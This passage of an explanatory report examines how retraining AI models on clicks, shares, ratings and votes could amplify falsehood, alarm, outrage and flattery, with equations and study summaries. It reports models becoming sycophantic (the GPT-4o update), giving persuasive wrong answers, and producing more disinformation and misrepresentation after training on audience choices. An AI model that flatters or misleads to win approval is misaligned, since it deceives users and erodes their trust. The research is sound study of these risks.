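Companies also have a commercial incentive to be accurate, because customers may leave if they get bad answers. In a Pew survey cited by Altay and colleagues, 63% of Americans said they had stopped using a news outlet because of fake news. Schaeffer and colleagues note that training on invented facts may be especially damaging for search companies. Search companies faced a similar problem before language models, when content farms employed people to write cheap articles that would attract search traffic. Shumailov and colleagues recount that Google moved such articles down its rankings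 and DuckDuckGo removed them.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which is evidence that this kind of correction can be fast. But the problem was conspicuous, and users had favoured the model in the company's own tests. Customers can only punish errors that they notice and trace to the product. They soon notice when a program won't run, but may never learn that a summary left out the size of a risk.

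### Where correction is slow

Vigilance works poorly on claims that readers can't check. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact probably has no relevant beliefs to compare the answer with, and has to rely on the source. A chatbot that has given the same person good recipes and working code may seem trustworthy on medicine as well. In the study by Wen and colleagues, even paid evaluators, who could check the passage, accepted most of the trained question-answering models' wrong answers.

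Some harms are too rare or arrive too late to affect the audience signal. If a chatbot tells 1,000 heater owners that there is nothing to worry about, and one heater in 5,000 overheats, then on average only 0.2 of these owners will have reason to regret a thumbs-up. By the time a heater overheats, the developer may also have trained the next model. Other harms fall on people who don't rate the answer. A landlord can rate an answer about whether the heater is safe for tenants, but the tenants who would be in a fire can't.

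Human vigilance is most in doubt when people want a claim to be true. In a *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agreed that people are less gullible than many assume, but was not persuaded that this makes successful deception rare. The political experiment by Altay and colleagues supports Mercier, since participants did not forgive false stories even when the stories favoured their party. But they were judging a stranger or an unknown outlet, and the stories were easy to doubt.

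Altay and colleagues suggest several reasons why people share stories they suspect are false. A story may be funny, it may help their side, or it may be so interesting if true that its implausibility matters less. One of the most shared fake stories of 2018 was about a lottery winner who dumped $200,000 worth of manure on a former boss's lawn. Friends are unlikely to think less of someone for sharing it, but a model trained on popular stories could learn to invent more like it.

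## What clicks, shares, ratings and votes each reward

The evidence that selection favors threats and bad news comes mainly from people who retold stories or chose what to pass on, while the evidence that it favors flattery comes from people and programs that rated replies. Both views could therefore be right, each for the kind of selection it is based on. If so, a news app that trains on clicks will accumulate different errors than a chatbot that trains on thumbs-up ratings.

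Clicks, shares, ratings and purchases are likely to reward different qualities because people make these choices in different circumstances. A reader clicks in private, before seeing the text. People usually share in front of friends or followers, who may judge them for it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer is judging a reply to their own question. A buyer risks money.

### The same story retold and shared

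Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested retelling and sharing with the same three short stories, one each for negative, threatening and disgusting content. Each story had a neutral version that differed in one detail. The disgusting story attributed a hospital outbreak to contaminated faeces in the toilets, while its neutral version said the disease could spread by touch.

In the first experiment, 1,080 people in the UK formed chains of three, with 60 chains for each version of each story. Each person read a story and rewrote it as if telling a friend. More of the story survived in the negative and threatening versions than in the neutral ones, but disgust made no reliable difference.

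Another 1,200 people read the original stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends. The negative detail raised the odds of sharing by about 90% in the anonymous group and 80% in the friends group. Threat had no significant effect in either group. Disgust reduced sharing in the anonymous group and had no significant effect in the friends group. People were willing to share 27% of the stories they saw in the anonymous group and 18% in the friends group.

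Threat was the only content that helped in retelling but not in sharing, and even this contrast is uncertain. People were slightly more willing to share the threatening version, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. The retelling result also depends on the scoring. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between versions, the threat survived no better than its neutral counterpart, but disgust did have an advantage. The threat seems to have helped people remember the rest of the story. Each kind of content was also tested with only one story, so the effect of threat is hard to separate from the effect of that particular story.

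Acerbi suggested that sharing may be less biased than retelling because it doesn't rely on memory. The earlier experiments with urban legends hinted at the opposite, since mildly disgusting material lasted longer in retelling than in chains based on choice. If Acerbi is right, a loop that selects by shares might get most of its excess warnings from the model's summaries rather than from the audience, since ChatGPT strongly favoured threats when summarising.

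Blaine and Boyer's volunteers preferred to pass on warnings, but they had to pass on most of a product description and could only choose which sentences to drop. Acerbi's participants could choose not to share the story. Social media users also have that choice, while an editor shortening a product review has to decide which sentences to cut, as Blaine and Boyer's volunteers did.

Other experiments also give little support to the idea that people like to spread alarm. Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018) ran six online studies of what people in the United States choose to pass on. In two, participants more often passed on positive, calm stories than negative, arousing ones about threats and social interactions. In two others, participants were more willing to send upsetting stories to friends than to strangers or people they disliked. In another, people preferred to pass on stories they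 had altered themselves, a preference that could favour AI drafts that users edit before posting.

Stubbersfield reviewed such work and concluded that the evidence for a preference for threats and bad news is strongest for attention and memory, and inconsistent for sharing. In one experiment he describes, people favoured negative content only when the listener was absent. In another, positive wording made arguments about vaccines more likely to be shared, but no more memorable. Selecting AI text by shares could therefore favour cheerful exaggeration in some settings.

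### Clicks on headlines

Upworthy, a website known for viral headlines, gathered evidence about clicks on a very large scale by randomly showing visitors different headlines for the same story. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines and tested the most promising, much as a developer might have a model write many candidates and keep the one readers prefer.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015. Visitors saw the headlines 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. An average headline drew 13,900 clicks per million showings, so one more negative word would add about 320.

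The competing headlines led to the same story, so gloomier events cannot explain the effect. But editors did not insert negative words at random, so a negative headline may have differed from its rivals in other ways. The researchers adjusted for length and reading difficulty, and the result held with other word lists and on a site that presented itself as a source of positive news.

Robertson and colleagues expected words related to fear and anger to increase clicks. Fear words slightly reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Sad words increased clicks. Similarly, Acerbi found that negative content had an advantage in shares but threat did not. Neither result fits well with the argument about missed dangers, which predicts a preference for threats in particular. But counting fear words is a crude way to find warnings, because a warning such as "Check your heater tonight"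 contains no obvious fear word.

The preference for negative content also appears outside news. In three experiments, Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred negative and arousing media regardless of their mood.

Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, and the researchers thought the style might have worked best while it was new. If readers tire of a formula, a loop that keeps collecting new clicks will reward it less, which supports the sceptics. A developer who trains on old clicks would miss the change.

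The analysis did not check whether the headlines were accurate, and a headline containing "wrong" or "awful" may describe its story accurately. The tests are therefore strong evidence that a negative slant attracts clicks, but only indirect evidence that falsehood does.

### Shares and false news

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how true and false stories were shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. It traced about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed, involving about 3 million people in total.

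False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjustment for the original account's age, number of followers and other features. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers and to be less active, so influential accounts do not explain the difference. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally.

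Vosoughi and colleagues favoured novelty as the explanation. They compared the topics of each rumour with those of tweets that a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that the false rumours were less like what people had already seen. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy, anticipation and trust. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets. If it does, selection by shares would favour surprising fabrications, whether or not they are frightening.

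In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in shape, such as how many steps a story travelled, almost disappeared. False stories still reached more people, as one would expect if each person who saw one were slightly more likely to share it. The reanalysis undermines the idea that falsehood spreads in a special pattern, but this matters less for a retraining loop, because a developer who selects popular texts would normally count shares and ignore how the texts spread.

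A more serious limit is the choice of stories. Fact-checkers investigate claims that someone has reason to doubt, so the true stories in the study were unusual and included few routine reports. The 70% figure therefore cannot be applied to news in general. It is also compatible with Altay and colleagues' finding that people were reluctant to share implausible fake news, because a rumour could succeed on Twitter by convincing or amusing just enough of the people who saw it.

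Shares may also reward moral outrage more than clicks do. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier analysis of Twitter debates that found about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional, such as a word of condemnation. At Upworthy, moral words reduced clicks. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that people read in private but share in public, where they may want to show which group they belong to. But the two studies used different platforms, topics and word lists, so privacy is only one possible reason for the contrast.

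### What people engage with and what they say they want

We can't tell from retweet counts whether people want to see angry posts or just follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated these possibilities by auditing Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including retweets, replies and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of them in mixed order.

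The ranking favoured anger, especially in politics. Its political tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by a large margin of 0.75 standard deviations, and were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. Yet users said they wanted to see these political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. For tweets on all subjects together, they slightly preferred the ranked selection. Engagement was therefore a misleading guide to what users wanted mainly for political tweets.

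The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about as common in both feeds.

Trying to fix a loop by asking people what they want instead of counting clicks could reduce provocation but favour agreement, the same preference that makes chatbots sycophantic. The test was small, since each feed drew on only about 20 tweets and engagement had selected half of them. With more choice, users might have picked polite posts from the other side. The audit also did not measure whether the tweets were true.

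Different kinds of engagement can also reward different things. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as tradition and caring. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the feed tended to promote posts that did not (−0.15).

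Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies had almost no correlation with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). One explanation is that people reply to argue. Replies are rare, but the platform has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may keep showing people posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues had individual engagement data from only 149 people and did not test this mechanism experimentally.

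The same problem could affect a chatbot. Meta's team kept two user signals for its AI characters, and one was whether the user continued the conversation. A user who writes back to complain about a false answer also continues the conversation. A thumbs-up is harder to misread in this way, but the flattery experiments showed that it favours other errors.

### People who learn from likes

Audience signals also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied the closest human parallel to training a model on feedback. They trained a classifier to recognise tweets that blamed or condemned someone for a moral wrong, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

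When a user's outraged tweets earned twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how often people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets. For negative language in general, the effect was weaker in one group of users and absent in another. People who had used the platform longer responded less to new feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

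Other events could have caused both the likes and the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral political tweet, trying to earn likes. When outrage earned more likes, they gradually chose it more often. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead, so practice alone did not explain the shift towards outrage.

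Participants also learned by watching. Before choosing, some scrolled through a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets were outraged. In the first experiment, the odds that their first choice would be an outraged tweet were nearly five to one, before they had received any likes. These participants then relied less on likes. A language model can learn both from ratings of its own replies and from texts that other people have already made popular.

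Outrage can be justified, and Brady and colleagues did not measure whether people's accusations became less accurate. The effect of a single day's feedback was also small. Still, the comparison suggests that audience selection can affect human-written text before any model trains on it. Developers who use such text as reference data may be adding more of the slant they want to remove.

### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

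Most of this evidence predates the spread of AI writing. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) examines 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it, and the researchers then compared posts by the same author.

A rise of 0.1 in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of this association. Length accounted for 60%, because AI-assisted posts were longer and longer posts received more engagement. Links accounted for another 34%, because AI-assisted posts contained fewer of them and posts with a link received 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts.

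The result for links is the most relevant to accuracy because some links lead to the source of a claim, though others advertise a product. If a loop selects posts with more engagement, the next model may learn to leave sources out, which would make errors harder for readers to find. Audience selection would then reinforce the model's tendency to drop sources when it rewrites a text. LinkedIn's ranking could also contribute to the result, if it shows posts with links to fewer people.

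Requests such as "comment below" explained only about 5% of the association with engagement. But posts with such requests received about 60% more comments, and AI-assisted posts included them more often. A model trained on comment counts could learn to ask for comments without becoming any more informative.

LinkedIn also differs from Upworthy in that posts with more positive language received more engagement, though AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive than others. People on a professional network may be reluctant to look negative in front of colleagues and employers. A preference for bad news found on one site may therefore not hold on another, even if both record engagement.

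The study cannot show that AI writing caused the extra engagement. An author may use AI more carefully on important posts, or start using it during a wider effort to gain followers. Following authors over time doesn't solve this problem. Those whose AI scores rose gained 5.6% in engagement per post, and those whose scores fell lost 6.4%, but people who lose interest in LinkedIn might both use less AI and write duller posts. The researchers also did not adjust for how many people saw each post, so they could not separate readers' choices from the platform's ranking.

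The detector also wrongly put 6.6% of posts written before ChatGPT's release in its highest AI category. Wu and colleagues had no data on shares and did not measure accuracy. Their results support the narrower claim that some features common in AI-assisted posts are associated with more engagement on LinkedIn. After they adjusted for those features, the AI score made almost no difference to total engagement, so readers were not rewarding an AI style as such.

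### Purchases, votes and the signals compared

Buyers have a reason to check a claim before they purchase, because a false one can cost them money. But the seller records the sale before the buyer has used the product. Unless the developer also counts returns and later complaints, an assistant that says "yes" when the answer is "unknown" will get credit for the sale. Liang and colleagues found that training for immediate satisfaction produced this error, though they measured ratings, not purchases.

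Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two answers, and training on those votes made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In an election, one vote rarely changes the result, so a voter has little to gain from checking a claim, and a candidate may lose nothing by making a false claim that pleases supporters. The direct evidence about AI text in purchases and elections comes from simulated audiences.

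| Signal | Distortion it is likely to favour | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Negative slant, especially when context is missing | Strong for negative wording, from randomised tests with real readers; weak for falsehood. Fear words did not help. |
| Share | Surprising falsehoods; possibly one-sided outrage | Moderate for falsehood, from a large study limited to fact-checked stories; mixed for outrage and weak for threats |
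| Reply or comment | Provocation and missing sources | Weak for both, from observational studies that did not measure accuracy |
| Rating of one's own answer | Flattery, false reassurance and false certainty | Moderate, from training experiments and the GPT-4o update; no published test isolates the effect of real users' ratings |
| Purchase | Overstated claims about products | Weak, from simulated buyers and a related experiment on satisfaction |
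| Vote between two answers | Convincing wrong answers | Moderate, from one training experiment with human evaluators |
| Vote in an election | False or exaggerated claims that please supporters | Weak, from simulated voters |

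## How a small preference compounds over rounds of training

Some measured audience preferences are very slight. At Upworthy, for example, one more negative word raised the click rate by only 2.3%. Such a preference could still come to dominate a model's output if each round of training added to it, or it could disappear if the model undid it when rewriting the chosen texts. Scholars of cultural evolution also disagree about whether selection or rewriting has the stronger effect. A calculation with two versions of one story, using illustrative numbers rather than data from a real training loop, shows what the answer depends on.

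### Two versions of one story

Suppose a model describes the heater fault in only two ways. The alarming version falsely states that several homes burned down, while the accurate version reports that four of 20,000 heaters overheated. A share p of the model's texts is false. Readers see the texts in random pairs and choose one from each pair. The next model learns to write the two versions in the same proportions as readers chose them.

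Both texts in a pair are false with probability p², and readers then choose a false one whatever they prefer. A pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and readers choose the false version in 60% of mixed pairs. The next model's share of false texts is therefore

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p(1.2 − 0.2p).

While false texts are rare, almost all of them compete with accurate ones, and their share grows by nearly a fifth each round. The share rises from 5% to 12% after five rounds, 25% after ten and 71% after twenty. Growth slows once false texts compete mainly with each other, but the share keeps rising towards 100%. Meta's model for AI characters went through 15 generations, and in this example 15 rounds would bring the share of false texts to 47%.

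The share p changes by 0.2p(1 − p) per round, which is largest when the two versions are equally common and close to zero when one is rare. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe this dependence on variety as typical of selection. Rewriting, by contrast, can change every text in the same direction even if all the texts start out alike.

The result after ten rounds depends heavily on how strong the preference is. If the false version's only advantage were one extra negative word, with the effect measured at Upworthy, readers would choose it in about 50.6% of mixed pairs, and its share would rise from 5% to only 5.6% in ten rounds. On Twitter, false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. With that advantage, the false version would win 63% of mixed pairs, and its share would reach 36% after ten rounds. Neither study compared false and accurate versions of the same story, so neither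 provides the right number for the equation.

### When the model also rewrites

Now suppose the model corrects a fraction c of the false texts that readers selected, perhaps because it has learned about heaters from other sources. The next share becomes

(1 − c) × p(1.2 − 0.2p).

While false texts are rare, each one leads to about 1.2(1 − c) false texts in the next round, where c is the fraction of false texts the model corrects. If c is above one sixth, this number is below one and the falsehood dies out, even though readers still prefer it. If the model corrects only 10% of false texts, their share settles near 44%, where the model corrects them as fast as readers' choices add them. If it corrects 15%, the share settles near 12%.

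The share can take many rounds to reach its final level. With 10% correction, a share that starts at 5% reaches only about 10% after ten rounds, so a ten-round experiment would give little idea of the eventual 44%.

Neither the readers' preference nor the rewriting always determines the outcome. Henrich and Boyd reached a different conclusion from their model of beliefs about the moon, in which even a slight preference decided it. But rewriting in that model only moved each belief towards the nearer extreme, never across to the other side, which is like setting c to zero in the heater example. Once some texts can cross over, as in Claidière and Sperber's reply, the rate of crossing matters as much as the readers' preference.

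A model can also keep introducing errors as it rewrites texts, as in the sceptics' example, where the faulty share settled at 20%. That share settles at 33% if readers also prefer faulty texts by 60 to 40, and at 13% if they prefer accurate texts by the same margin.

The original 20% could arise without any audience preference, much as a chain of learners can settle at their shared prior whatever the first learner believed. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argued that culture can also arise and persist without selection.

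### Selection and rewriting in one table

Claidière and colleagues proposed a way to describe both processes together. For each version in the present round, a matrix lists how many texts of each version it leads to, on average, in the next. With 10% correction, and while the false version is still rare, the heater example looks like this:

| | False texts next round | Accurate texts next round |
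|---|---|---|
| Each false text now | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| Each accurate text now | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how well each version reproduces itself. The other two cells show how often each version turns into the other. If those cells are close to zero, the version with the larger number on the diagonal takes over, which is ordinary selection. The false version has the larger number here, but the 0.12 in the top row keeps it from taking over completely.

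Claidière and colleagues give an example in which rewriting determines the result. English speakers borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" starts out very rare, it ends up with 86% of uses. Since both pronunciations are repeated at the same rate, the difference comes entirely from people who hear one and say the other.

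Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction and think it useful to ask how much of a version's success comes from selection. They offered the matrices as an aid to thinking, not as a finished model. For instance, the fixed numbers are a simplification. In the heater example, the 1.08 falls to 1 as the false share approaches 44%, because a false text then competes with more false texts.

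The numbers also depend on what counts as one item. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that the same event can look like selection or rewriting at different levels of detail. When a model drops the sentence with the figure "four of 20,000" from a summary, a researcher counting whole summaries sees an accurate text become misleading, while one counting sentences sees the warning survive and the figure disappear, with no sentence altered. Researchers would have to choose a unit before measuring c in a real loop.

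### Mixing in reference data

Developers rarely train a model only on text from its own loop. Let w be the fraction of the training text that comes from the loop, and suppose that 5% of the texts in the reference data are false. Without any correction by the model, the next share is

0.05(1 − w) + w × p(1.2 − 0.2p).

| Training text from the loop | False texts in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
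| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

As long as there is some reference data, the initial share of false texts does not affect these results. A loop that starts with only false texts still ends at 6% if half the training text comes from outside.

The steep rise between 80% and 90% has the same cause as the threshold for correction. Each round, readers' choices multiply the share of a rare falsehood by about 1.2, and mixing multiplies the loop's contribution by w. If w is below five sixths, the product is less than one and the reference data keeps the falsehood rare. If w is higher, the falsehood spreads until readers are mostly choosing between false texts. A developer who gradually replaced reference data with loop text might therefore see little change for a long time, followed by a large one.

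If all the reference data were accurate, making it 10% of the training text would have exactly the same effect as having the model correct 10% of the selected falsehoods. Errors in the reference data limit how far the share of false texts can fall. If 20% of the reference texts were false, that share would settle at 24% even if reference data made up half the training text.

### Amplifying whatever users prefer

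Real models write far more than two versions of a text. Ferbach and colleagues analysed the general case, in which users choose among K candidates and pick output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much they like it. One round of selection multiplies the share of x by the average, over the rivals it might meet, of

K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r for its K − 1 rivals).

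With two candidates and a 60 to 40 preference, this average is the factor 1.2 − 0.2p from the heater example.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It therefore rises fastest while outputs differ widely in appeal, and stops rising once the less popular outputs have vanished and the rest are equally popular. Those that remain keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the original model, so selection never favours an accurate text over a false one that readers like just as much.

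Archaeologists have found something similar in prehistoric arrowheads, according to Acerbi and Mesoudi. Arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, perhaps because hunters copied the most successful among them, while those from California varied widely, perhaps because each maker adjusted the design by trial and error. Later experiments confirmed that copying successful hunters and learning by trial and error can produce these patterns.

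Falsehoods spread faster when users choose among more candidates. With a very large number of candidates and the same preference, the ratio of false to accurate texts would grow by half each round, and the false version's share would rise from 5% to 75% in ten rounds, rather than to 25%. To eliminate the falsehoods, the model would have to correct more than a third of those selected, instead of a sixth.

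In this limit, repeated selection is equivalent to RLHF, and each round adds the same amount to the strength of optimisation. In the earlier flattery example, where raters preferred agreement by 60 to 40, the strongest optimisation raised agreement from 20% to 94%. Ten rounds of selection from very many candidates would produce the same increase without a reward model.

Reference data limits how far a preference can compound. Choosing between two candidates can at most double an output's share in one round. If a third of the training data comes from the loop, no output can become more than twice as common as in the reference data, however strongly users prefer it. Ferbach and colleagues proved a corresponding limit on the overall distance between the model's output and the reference data. Their limit holds only if less than half of the training data comes from the loop, or less than a quarter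 if users choose among four candidates. These limits are conservative, since the false share in the heater example stays near 6% even when half the training data comes from the loop.

These results assume that users' tastes never change and that each new model reproduces its training mixture perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues tested the results on small image models. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, and an automated selector that favoured aeroplanes chose 2,500 of them for training, until the output collapsed to aeroplanes.

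Another of their tests is more relevant to falsehood. The chooser favoured pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. Some kinds of object are easier to identify than others, so the mix of objects still became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the mix stayed roughly even. Similarly, readers who only want clear, firm prose could end up selecting false certainty if unsupported claims tend to be clearer and firmer than careful ones.

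User choices already shape some image collections. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only pictures that users enlarged.

### Why the mathematics cannot name the distortion

The score r(x) represents whatever users prefer, and the proof does not assume that they prefer alarm, flattery or truth. Swapping the labels "false" and "accurate" does not change the equations in the heater example. If readers preferred the accurate version by 60 to 40, its share would grow from 5% to 25% in ten rounds, and the loop would reduce falsehood rather than increase it.

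People who expect threats or flattery to accumulate are therefore making a claim about r. People who expect the model's habits to prevail are claiming that rewriting is strong compared with readers' preferences, while sceptics are claiming that correction and reference data are strong compared with those preferences. The equations show what would follow from each claim, but only experiments with readers and models can measure the preference and the rate of rewriting, and both may differ from one topic to another.

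Someone can also introduce a preference the audience doesn't hold by manipulating its choices, as a company might by paying for clicks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines this case. In its tests on small image models, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the training loop from the manipulation.

### When tastes follow the model

What people read can also change their tastes. Wei and colleagues point to experiments in which opinionated AI writing assistants shifted their users' views. In their mathematical model, users prefer outputs whose features, such as tone or topic, match their tastes. After each round, tastes move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new AI model's output. Readers who see mostly alarming summaries would therefore gradually come to prefer them and select more of them.

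Without reference data, such a loop can have many different outcomes. Wei and colleagues proved that an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only one, while tastes settle on its features. Claidière and colleagues include a similar case in their matrices, in which each version slightly suppresses the other and the more common one drives out its rival. If two versions of a story were equally appealing at first and readers came to prefer the more familiar one, a false version that began with a 55% share could take over, while the same version starting at 45% would disappear.

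The proof applies only to much larger leads than this. One output must already make up more than three quarters of what the model produces, tastes must already lie close to that output, and no other output can have the same features. If a false summary and an accurate one match on every feature that readers respond to, selection gives neither an advantage.

With enough reference data, the loop instead approaches the same outcome from any starting point. The share of reference data needed to guarantee this depends on τ, a number that measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs. Even with τ = 1, a setting at which selection hardly changed the output in the researchers' tests, reference data would have to make up more than 99.7% of the training data. With τ = 5, the value in their main experiments, less than one part in ten billion of the training data could come from the loop.

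In practice, much less reference data was enough. The researchers trained an image model for 20 rounds, starting from about equal numbers of ten kinds of object. Without real images as reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% if the simulated users initially liked aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate if they initially liked cats. When half the training images were real, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. When 90% were real, the mix stayed nearly even whichever object users initially liked.

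These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes. With β = 0.01, tastes could move at most 18% of the way to a new position in 20 rounds, so the aeroplanes became dominant mainly because users liked them from the start. Higher values of β mostly changed how quickly one kind became dominant. The researchers did not test whether users who begin with no preference come to prefer a kind that is slightly more common in the early output.

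A second experiment used GPT-2, a small and old language model, on four categories of news. When the simulated users liked sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. But GPT-2 was a poor match for the theory. Even when it trained only on an even mixture of the four categories, it did not write them in equal amounts, and the proportions fluctuated from round to round. The model's own tendencies thus affected the result even in a test designed to study selection. Neither experiment measured whether the output was true.

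### Choosing reference data by cost

Wei and colleagues also worked out how to choose reference data cheaply. The developer lists the kinds of output to protect, a minimum share for each, and the cost of collecting one example of each kind. The method assumes the worst case, in which the loop contributes no examples of the protected kinds and the reference data must supply the whole minimum. If frogs must make up 8% of the output and a third of the training images are reference data, about 24% of that third must be frogs. For each amount of reference data, a standard technique, linear programming, finds the cheapest mixture that meets the minimums, and the developer picks the cheapest of these.

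In a test with images, the goal was to keep four kinds of object above 8% each although users preferred aeroplanes.

| Reference data | Share of training images | Cost per round | Protected kinds after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| Even mixture | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The method met the goal at about two-thirds the cost of the even mixture that also met it. It fell short with GPT-2, where the goal was to keep world news above 15%. The researchers raised the target in their calculation to 40% to allow for GPT-2's tendencies, but world news still reached only 14%.

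A news app could use the method to protect summaries that state how likely a danger is. It would first need a reliable way to recognise such summaries, and accurate ones are harder to recognise than frogs.

### Several models at once

Models also learn from each other's output. A news agency's model might train partly on articles that an app's model wrote and the app's readers chose. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two such models, each training on a mixture of real data, its own output and the other model's output. They proved that both models stabilise if each uses enough real data. The proof assumes that the error each model minimises is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks.

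Training a model on more user-selected output brings it closer to its users' tastes when it is the only model involved, but can have the opposite effect when it also trains on another model's output. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image models, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and one with simulated users who liked cool colours. They raised the share of selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its output more appealing to its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic training images came from the other model. When a larger share did, its output became less appealing to them, because many of the added images reflected the other users' taste.

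The same could happen to the news agency. If its editors prefer sober reports but many of its selected texts come from the app, training on more selected texts could make its reports more alarming.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an example with a caption model and an image model, in which the selected captions point in the direction users want but the final captions move the other way. The algebra therefore allows a reversal, but a real loop with their numbers would never settle at the calculated end point, because each training cycle multiplies part of the models' distance from it by about 1.6. Their simulation of a stable pair gives better support. When the models depended strongly on each other, more selection for one improved its own score and lowered the other's.

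The paper's last experiment used two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. In an extreme version of the loop, each trained only on the other's material. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but it got better at handling the kind of text the other normally worked with. A developer who tested the summariser only on long articles would have missed its improvement on short texts.

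## Experiments that train models on audience choices

A few experiments train a language model on what an audience picked and then check its new texts, which comes close to measuring readers' preferences and the model's rewriting together. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used this method for sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight billion parameters each. For each task, the model received 1,024 real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, or news articles. It wrote two competing texts about each one, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different personas, who commented on both texts and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like.

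El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the more popular text, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the less popular one. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each reader wrote about the two texts. These comments can include reasons that a vote leaves out, such as that readers liked a pitch's details about battery life but found its opening dull.

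On 1,024 new sources, the trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of simulated choices against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then judged how many texts showed each of five kinds of bad behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
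| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

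Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten rows, whichever training method the researchers used. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell even though simulated readers liked the posts more.

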